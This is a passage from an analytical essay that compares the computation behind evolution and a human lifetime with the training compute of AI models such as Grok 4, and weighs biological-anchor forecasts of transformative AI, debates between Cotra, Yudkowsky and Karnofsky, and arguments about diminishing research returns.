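| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained program |

The table leaves out evolution because engineers design AI models. Natural selection produced a genome that makes a brain grow and learn, much as programmers write code that sets up a network and trains it. On this view, evolution's 10^41 FLOP corresponds to the computation in AI researchers' thinking, perhaps 3 x 10^27 FLOP.

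Byrnes's main reason is that automated search suits programs that run quickly and are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles, so people can invent them directly. They can also take weeks to run, so testing millions of them would take a very large amount of computation. Engineers who wanted flying machines likewise studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding machines over many generations.

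Language models fit this scheme imperfectly, as Byrnes partly acknowledged. Training gave GPT-3 the ability to learn a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Nobody programmed this ability, which is called in-context learning. Byrnes doubted that it would be enough for AGI, but models have since become much better at it, as Astra's results on unfamiliar games show. Gradient descent therefore does some of what evolution did, because it produces a way of learning as well as knowledge.

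### Five hundred lifetimes

Cotra's lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs from birth to about age 32, which is roughly 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP/s x 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Training Grok 4 took 5 x 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the computation of one human lifetime. GPT-3 took only about a third of a lifetime's computation and GPT-4 about twenty lifetimes' worth, so training compute passed one lifetime's computation between 2020 and 2023. Counting only the first 15 years of life would only double the number of lifetimes.

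A model can train on many human lifetimes of experience while using less computation than one lifetime. Cotra calculated that a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, but training GPT-3 took less computation than one lifetime because it used far less per word. At a reading speed of three tokens per second, its training used about 3 x 10^12 FLOP per second of reading, while a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second. The contrast is greater for AlphaStar, which trained on 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft with a tenth of one lifetime's computation.

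Cotra expected transformative AI to take more than 10^24 FLOP. She moved her median estimate up to 10^27, partly because models need so much data and partly because babies may start with useful expectations that a model has to learn. She also cited a brief comparison in which human technologies typically took a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts. Ruling out amounts of compute that companies could already afford raised the median to about 10^28. She still gave the anchor a weight of only 5%, because a figure this low implied that companies had missed a very cheap opportunity.

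In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes replied that companies can't use an algorithm nobody has invented. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks. He thought that once people understood this algorithm, running it could take far less than 10^24 FLOP. For example, the brain might use thirty neurons to send a wave of activity round a loop, while a program could calculate a sine wave with one line of code. The 10^15 FLOP/s estimate already includes the computation needed to imitate neurons, so adding an allowance for inefficient human engineering would count the same inefficiency twice.

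His argument is about an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. It gives a reason to think that 10^24 FLOP could be enough for some future system, but not that gradient descent on text is as efficient as the brain's learning.

### How much computation a brain performs

The figure of 500 lifetimes is only as reliable as the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, which comes mainly from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). According to a summary from Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain. One of his methods, which estimates the computation needed to reproduce signalling between neurons and the changes involved in learning, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

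Researchers have not since agreed on a better number. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10^15, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 from the literature. The range is wide because researchers disagree about what to count. Some count a signal at a synapse as one operation, while others include the processing inside a neuron's branches or the slower effects of brain chemicals.

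| Brain computation (FLOP/s) | One lifetime (FLOP) | Grok 4's training in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 |
| 10^16 | 10^25 | 50 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 |
| 1.7 x 10^18 | 1.7 x 10^27 | 0.3 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.0005 |

The two sides are equal at 5 x 10^17 FLOP/s. Above that, Grok 4 needed less computation than one person.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives estimates on both sides of that line, from 8.6 x 10^16 to 1.7 x 10^18 FLOP/s. These assume that every neuron fires as fast as it physically can, 1,000 to 2,000 times per second. Real neurons fire far less often, so this assumption overstates how much computation the brain performs. Cotra used an estimate of 0.1 to 2 signals per second at each synapse. The last row of the table, the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range, is probably more computation than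 a brain has the energy to perform. The more likely values therefore put Grok 4's training compute between a few lifetimes and tens of thousands of lifetimes.

Comparing energy use avoids the need to estimate the brain's FLOP/s. Epoch AI puts the electricity used to train Grok 4 at 310 gigawatt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours in 32 years, so the training used as much energy as about 55,000 brains over that period. This ratio reflects the efficiency of both the chips and the learning, so more efficient chips would reduce it even if models learned no faster.

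### Is evolution part of a brain's training?

Hoogland, who put evolution at least 15 orders of magnitude behind gradient descent, rejected the comparison with a lifetime. He thought a trained model should be compared with a working brain, and the model's training with the brain's training, which he said "is called evolution". When Byrnes recommended the lifetime figure in the comments, Hoogland replied that Cotra's anchor was still four to five orders of magnitude above gradient descent.

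That reply seems to use the wrong number. Four to five orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute is about 10^28 FLOP, which is Cotra's adjusted guess for transformative AI. The brain's total is 10^24 FLOP, only three times what GPT-3 used.

A better defence of Hoogland's position, made elsewhere in the same discussion, is that people may learn quickly from a few examples because much of their training took place in their ancestors, before they were born. Leaving evolution out would then be like measuring only the last stage of a model's training. Another commenter objected that DNA doesn't contain Mandarin or English, yet children learn them within a few years. Both points are right, because people evolved the ability to learn languages but still have to learn a particular one in childhood.

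### How many people it takes to make a Go champion

One commenter argued that a single lifetime understates the computation needed to produce a human Go champion, even if evolution is left out. Training MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, produces a player of champion strength every time. No one can be sure that a particular baby will grow up to be a Go champion, so many people have to try, and nearly all of them fall short.

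The commenter gave three counts of how many people to include. The lowest is the tens of thousands of children who study full-time at Go schools hoping to turn professional. The middle count is the roughly one hundred million people who know how to play, and the upper limit is the total population of China, South Korea and Japan, about 1.4 billion. A human champion also declines after five to ten years and has to be replaced, whereas a trained program keeps its strength.

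With 20,000 students at 10^24 FLOP each, producing a champion takes 2 x 10^28 FLOP, about 70,000 times the training compute of AlphaGo Zero. The highest count gives 1.4 x 10^33 FLOP, and evolution's total is still more than 70 million times larger.

Another commenter replied that Go players also learn to cook, file their taxes, watch television and see in three dimensions, and that a society gets its champions as a by-product of raising people. The first commenter answered that nobody who wants a Go champion cares whether the champion has depth perception, so these abilities only add to the resources needed to train one.

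That answer is fair if the goal is a Go program, but it is a poor measure of how efficiently brains learn. A rough correction is to count only the computation done during practice. Ten years at eight hours a day is about 10^8 seconds, or 10^23 FLOP, a third of what AlphaGo Zero used. The total for 20,000 students is still 2 x 10^27 FLOP, about 7,000 times AlphaGo Zero's, so humans use more computation only when the other students are counted.

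Counting every student is questionable, because there is only one world champion, and the number of students per champion would stay the same even if every student became twice as good. A fixed standard, such as the strength of an average professional, would give a much smaller multiplier. No multiplier works for AlphaGo Zero's level, though, because no human has reached it.

The exchange also raises a problem for the figure of 500 lifetimes. A language model can write software, translate between dozens of languages and answer questions about law and medicine, while a person usually specializes in only one of these. If the model should be compared with several hundred specialists, most of the difference disappears. However, each specialist would have to repeat much of the same basic learning, which the model needs to do only once.

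### Cannell's comparison of brains and networks

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI, compared eight brains or brain regions with nine artificial networks by their lifetime computation, which is the computation per step multiplied by the number of steps. He proposed that this quantity largely determines how capable a system is, if its design is reasonably efficient. The table gives four of his pairings, with brain operations treated as FLOP.

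| Brain or brain region | Lifetime computation | Network he thought roughly comparable | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10^17 | DQN, which plays Atari games | 4 x 10^15 |
| Owl monkey's visual cortex | 10^21 | CLIP, which classifies images | 10^21 |
| Cat | 2 x 10^21 | VPT, which plays Minecraft | 5 x 10^22 |
| Human language regions | 10^24 | GPT-3 | 3 x 10^23 |

Each network's training computation is within a factor of about 25 of its biological counterpart's. If the pairings are fair, gradient descent and learning in brains need broadly similar amounts of computation, and there is no gap of fourteen orders of magnitude to explain. Cannell's figure for a whole human brain is 10^25, ten times Cotra's. By that figure, Grok 4's training would equal 50 lifetimes.

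The comparison's weak point is how it pairs AI models with brains. Cannell matched DQN with a bee and VPT with a cat by his own judgement of their intelligence, and VPT also learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft, a kind of training cats don't get. Other pairings have better support. Image recognition models and the visual cortex both process images, and Cannell cited brain-imaging studies that found similarities between language models and the brain's language regions.

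Small animals pose a further problem because they learn relatively little. By Cannell's figures, GPT-3's training took three million times as much computation as a bee's lifetime. Hoogland also compared GPT-3 with a bee, but he counted the evolution of bees and put the bee's total at least 15 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's. A bee's brain owes much of its ability to its genes, so a few days of learning can't account for all the computation that produced that ability. Cannell accepted that evolution matters more than learning in the smallest brains. He thought learning played a larger part in people, who have large brains and long childhoods and learn from earlier generations through language.

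### What researchers say pretraining resembles

Several researchers place pretraining somewhere between evolution and a human lifetime of learning, because the model starts with random parameters, unlike a baby's brain, and pretraining fills it with facts, which evolution does not do.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that pretraining is a "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to reach a starting point from which further learning can work. A zebra runs within minutes of being born, so evolution must have built that ability in, and pretraining similarly builds abilities into a model. Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, not the knowledge, since the genome is far too small to specify every synapse. Karpathy answered that pretraining both stores knowledge and forms the internal machinery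 for in-context learning. He thought models might be better off without much of the knowledge.

Sutskever was more sceptical of the analogy. He told Patel in late 2025 that he didn't think pretraining had a human analogue, though it is meant to play the role of both evolution and early life. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that pretraining falls on a spectrum between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

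*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) gives some experimental support for a limited version of the analogy. Stable conditions favoured learning stored in a model's parameters, while reliable cues in the prompt favoured in-context learning. Biologists see a similar division between traits fixed by evolution and traits that adjust within a lifetime. The comparison covers only what these processes achieve, not how they work.

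Other researchers have given networks an evolutionary stage. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) alternated evolution and ordinary training on the same weights, and found that evolved networks learned faster on small tasks. In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) gave a language model an inherited pattern of connections before training it on 100 million tokens. This model did as well as or better than two closely matched models.

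Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) separate the two stages most clearly in *Learning to Learn a Language*. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 150 billion tokens of artificial sequences. A small random program generated each sequence, and no program appeared twice, so the model couldn't memorise a language and had to learn how to work one out. They then froze its parameters and gave it Wikipedia text in six languages it had never seen. Its prediction error fell from 8 bits per byte, the score for blind guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes.

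By the usual formula, the first stage took about 3 x 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of one human lifetime. People can therefore design training that gives a model a general ability to learn the patterns of a language with very little compute. However, the model learned to predict text, which is much less than a child learns. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also chose their generator's settings partly by how well the results carried over to real languages. The first stage also shows that gradient descent can do a job that Byrnes assigned to programmers and Hoogland assigned to evolution.

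### Which question each comparison answers

The comparison with evolution is about how much computation it takes to find a capable learner when nobody designs it, whereas the comparison with a lifetime is about how much a learner needs once it exists. Only the first involves natural selection, so we couldn't work out how inefficient natural selection is even from a perfect estimate of a lifetime's computation. We could use that estimate to compare gradient descent with the brain's own way of learning. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain seems more efficient, unless the model's greater breadth makes up for the difference.

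Grok 4's training falls between the two cases, because people designed the learning algorithm but the model still had to acquire what a newborn brain already has. A fair human total would be one lifetime plus the part of evolution's computation that pretraining repeats. Nobody knows how large that part is, but if it were just one hundred-trillionth of the whole, it would add 10^27 FLOP to the human total, and Grok 4 would have used half as much computation as a person instead of 500 times as much.

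## What the gap has been used to argue

Cotra estimated evolution's computation to help forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI. Comparing that estimate with the training compute of current models suggests a reply to the complexity brake, Allen and Greaves's argument that progress on intelligence must slow. Neither argument depends on an exact figure for the raw gap, but both rest on assumptions that the gap alone can't support.

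### How much weight to give evolution

Cotra divided her probability among six guesses at the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. Three of them, the neural network anchors, assume a model that performs about ten times as much computation per second as a brain, and they extrapolate the training data it needs from the trends of the time. They differ in their horizon, which is roughly how long the model acts before it gets a score. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, later proposed different weights.

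| Anchor | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Hobbhahn's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of half a minute | 10^31 | 20% | 24% |
| Genome | 3 x 10^33 | 10% | 1% |
| Neural network, horizon of nine hours | 3 x 10^34 | 30% | 35% |
| Neural network, horizon of a year | 10^38 | 15% | 17% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 3% |
| More than any of these | none | 10% | 10% |

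Each weight is the probability that the smallest workable training run takes about that much compute. Cotra could therefore give evolution only 10% and still be confident that a run of that size would work. Her weights add up to 80% for the smaller anchors and 90% with evolution included. Half of the evolution anchor's probability lies above its median of 10^41 FLOP, so her confidence that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough was at most 85%.

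She thought someone could defend a 25% chance that even the evolution anchor was too low, but didn't see how anyone could defend 50%. A training run that large was almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond any reasonable budget in 2020. It could train a model a hundred million times larger than the largest of the day, on far more data than the trends called for. Few experts had considered such a run, so even those who were very pessimistic about machine learning had no particular reason to think it would fail. It could still fail if gradient descent kept getting stuck in poor settings that no small change improves.

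In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn based the cut to 3% largely on the efficiency of gradient descent. If gradients reduce the required compute by five orders of magnitude, 10^41 FLOP becomes 10^36, which is between Cotra's anchors for horizons of nine hours and a year. The digit-recognition experiment therefore supports moving probability to the middle of the table, but not to the anchors that require the least compute.

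Hobbhahn's median estimate of when someone could afford the training was 2036, compared with Cotra's 2052. The weights probably explain little of the difference. He also assumed that algorithms improve about twice as fast as in Cotra's forecast, and that the model needs a third of a brain's computation per second, whereas Cotra assumed ten times a brain's. By December 2023 he had moved his median to 2030 or earlier.

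### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thought such estimates told forecasters almost nothing. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a series of imaginary dialogues. In one, set around 2006, somebody announces that evolution used 10^43 operations to produce the human brain, so AGI must be a long way off. (Yudkowsky notes that he has forgotten the exact figure.)

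Yudkowsky answers with a comparison to energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI would arrive the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they know so little about how brains compute.

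He also thought that the compute needed for AGI falls as people learn more about building it. Evolution provides a single point on the curve relating compute to knowledge, for a process with no knowledge, and nobody knows the shape of the rest of the curve.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, agreed that evolution's total was a poor central estimate. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he defended it as a loose upper limit, arguing that people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He had already recommended reading the whole report this way in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He said he would take a comparison based on energy seriously if AI systems reliably improved as they used more of it and began to show insect-like abilities at insect-like levels of power. He thought computation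 came much closer to meeting these conditions.

Yudkowsky also objected to upper limits because the method might not work at any size. He expected a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain to level off not far beyond GPT-3. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, but partly because developers changed how they train them, so nobody has tested exactly what he described.

This objection has less force against the evolution anchor, because natural selection did produce intelligence at least once. The anchor is a weak limit because it is so large. In the comments on Karnofsky's reply, one reader cited an estimate that a computer powered by the sun's entire output would perform about 10^36 FLOP/s, so it would need about a day to perform 10^41 FLOP. A limit that high is useful for forecasting the next few decades only if it also makes it more likely that much less compute would be enough.

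### Spreading probability evenly

Another reader argued that it does. Suppose someone is confident that 10^43 FLOP is enough for a task and that 10^23 is not, and knows nothing else. They should spread their probability evenly over the twenty orders of magnitude in between. Each order of magnitude then gets 5%, so there is a 50% chance that 10^33 FLOP is enough.

With current figures, the range starts at Grok 4's 5 x 10^26 FLOP, which did not produce transformative AI, and ends at Cotra's 10^41. The chance that C FLOP is enough is:

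log10(C / (5 x 10^26)) / 14.3

The next tenfold increase in training compute therefore has a 7% chance of being enough, and the chance reaches 50% at 7 x 10^33 FLOP. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the chance would rise by about five percentage points a year and reach 50% around 2035. Better algorithms would bring that date forward. But 7 x 10^33 FLOP is fourteen million times Grok 4's training compute, so growth is far from certain to continue that long.

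The table repeats the calculation with other totals from earlier sections.

| Upper limit (FLOP) | Assumption behind it | Chance for the next tenfold increase | Halfway point (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 x 10^36 | One nematode species at a time | 10% | 4 x 10^31 |
| 10^41 | Cotra's estimate | 7% | 7 x 10^33 |
| 4 x 10^49 | Most detailed neuron model | 4% | 10^38 |
| 10^61 | One run for each of 10^20 planets | 3% | 7 x 10^43 |

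Raising the upper limit by more than twenty-four orders of magnitude cuts the chance for the next tenfold increase by only a factor of about three. The argument's near-term answer is therefore fairly stable despite the uncertainty about neurons. The halfway point is much less stable, since it moves by twelve orders of magnitude.

A third reader defended the general idea with a thought experiment in which every country bans training runs more than ten times as large as the biggest so far, and someone then proves that a run a hundred times as large would be enough for human-level AI. The reader argued that people should then expect human-level AI sooner, even though the ban forbids a run of that size, because another decade of research might reduce the requirement from a hundred times to ten.

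The main critic in the discussion accepted this for small factors, since programmers often find ways to make an algorithm ten times faster. But a reduction of ten orders of magnitude usually comes from a different kind of algorithm, and the critic saw no reason why the old algorithm's compute should predict the new one's. The critic also asked whether the rule applied to space travel, so that if a proof showed a ship could reach another star with fuel Y times as energy-dense as today's, there would be a 50% chance that a factor of √Y was enough.

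The reader who had proposed the even spread called it a reasonable first guess for unknown numbers in general. This reader said that in classical computer science, reductions such as from 10^40 to 10^30 are routine, and that the running time of one algorithm is often a useful guide to that of a very different one. The two had different experience with algorithms, and neither gave data.

The rule's proponent meant it only as a starting point, and forecasters have other evidence. Models near the bottom of the range already do expert work in several fields, which makes the lower orders of magnitude more likely than an even spread implies. But the critic was right that neural networks could level off before they become transformative, however much computation evolution used.

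### How the forecasts have fared

According to *Biological Anchors*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. It is too early to judge these forecasts, but their inputs can already be checked. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on the same blog, checks them and concludes that most of Cotra's assumptions have held up and that the 2050s no longer look like a plausible date for transformative AI.

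The error came mainly from underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. Effective compute is the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year. In 2025 John Crox compared this with data and projections from Epoch AI and found growth of 10.7-fold a year. The forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but algorithms became about three times as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3 times. Over ten years, this difference compounds to a factor of more than 4,000.

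Cotra had based her rate of algorithmic progress largely on image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it directly. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had written that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

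With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's version gives a date of 2030. Cotra herself had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

The evolution anchor contributed little to the error. The review gives it as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure, but notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. Cotra's method therefore did reasonably well, but its performance is only a weak test of whether evolution's total is informative.

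The review gives Yudkowsky a mixed verdict. He expected a new kind of AI to make the calculations irrelevant, and none had appeared by the time of the review. But he also argued that the true date should be earlier than the 2050s, because researchers would find another approach if deep learning was going to take that long. An earlier date now looks likely because deep learning itself progressed faster than Cotra assumed.

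### The complexity brake and the reply to it

Allen and Greaves were arguing against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that machines would surpass all human abilities by 2045. In their 2011 article, quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, they wrote that "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software". They thought this understanding would come slowly, because breakthroughs in brain science arrive unpredictably and each deeper level of the subject requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories.

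According to AI Impacts, Allen and Greaves's argument covers three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating an equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely by 2045. They expected growing complexity to slow AI research as well as brain science, so engineers couldn't avoid the slowdown by ignoring the brain.

The comparison with evolution suggests this reply:

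1. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it.
2. Gradient descent produces many of the same abilities with far less compute.
3. A lack of understanding therefore need not stop progress.

Natural selection worked without any understanding. Yudkowsky said the main attraction of evolutionary search was that it "didn't require having any idea whatsoever of what you were doing", but he thought it needed far too much computation to be usable.

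Natural selection shows that a search without understanding can reach human intelligence, perhaps with a lot of luck. But it has never produced anything much more intelligent, so it can't show that such a search would reach the machines Kurzweil had in mind.

The claim about gradient descent is mostly right, although current models lack many of an animal's abilities. It also matters less to the reply than it seems. A search that takes 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP is feasible whether evolution used 10^41 FLOP or only 10^31, so the reply would hold even if Cotra's estimate were very wrong. The reason the search is feasible matters more. If it is feasible because people understood something, anything that slows further understanding could still delay the next improvement.

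People did contribute a great deal, but most of the design work concerned how to make a network learn, not how thinking works. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong to expect that software with such broad abilities would first require a deep theory of cognition. The success of gradient descent does not refute their separate claim that AI research slows as it advances.

The conclusion also assumes that new abilities will be about as easy to reach as earlier ones. Training a model to write software may take little compute, but training one to run a company for ten years may not. Gradient descent needs partly correct attempts to score better than wrong ones, so it fails on problems such as the hidden group of signals, where they don't. Human text also contains fewer examples of a skill the further the skill exceeds what people can do. AlphaZero got past this limit in board games because the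 rules provide a score at any level of play. Computer-checked mathematics has a similar advantage, but many everyday tasks have no such test.

### Diminishing returns and AI research by AI

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives a more careful case for expecting progress to slow. He is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes that self-improving AI will then accelerate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Capable models in 2026 don't refute his argument, because it concerns what happens after machines approach human intelligence.

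One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort. Progress can therefore stay steady while each researcher achieves much less. This also limits what we can conclude from the threefold annual gain in AI algorithms, since companies greatly increased their research spending over the same years.

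Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If AI speeds up nine tenths of the work without limit but doesn't speed up the last tenth, the work as a whole can become at most ten times faster. Building power stations and chip factories could be part of that last tenth.

His argument about intelligence itself is less convincing. He cites a survey that found exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. But the usual measure of strength in chess and Go, the Elo rating, is logarithmic. Each 400 points multiplies the expected odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in those odds. Whether returns diminish depends partly on the scale used, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

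Forecasters have tried to account for AI that speeds up AI research. Davidson's update of Cotra's model added a term for it, and his median date was 2043 instead of 2053. Hobbhahn listed the same effect among Cotra's omissions and gave the example of AI that finds faster ways to multiply matrices, the main arithmetic in neural networks. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, self-improvement had barely begun to have effects when the review appeared, so it doesn't explain why progress had already been faster than Cotra forecast.

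An OpenAI model found the proof about gradient-free methods that Kerger checked in Lean, so AI has also begun to contribute to the theory of search. More work of this kind would weaken the objection that gradient descent depends on people to set it up. But one proof doesn't show that AI research as a whole is getting faster.

The threefold annual gain in algorithms counts against the idea that AI research is already stalling, even if higher spending paid for much of that gain. Thorstad could accept this, because he distinguishes fast growth at one point in time from growth that lasts. He also argues that ideas run out because of the problem itself, not because of who works on it, so replacing human researchers with AI would not prevent this.

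The history of chips gives a rough sense of how long a single speed-up might last. An eighteenfold rise in effort over about 21 doublings means each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. If the efficiency of AI algorithms follows the same pattern, research that suddenly became twice as productive would return to its old pace after about five more doublings, which would take two to three years at recent rates of improvement. AI's contribution would have to keep growing as ideas became harder to find to avoid this slowdown.
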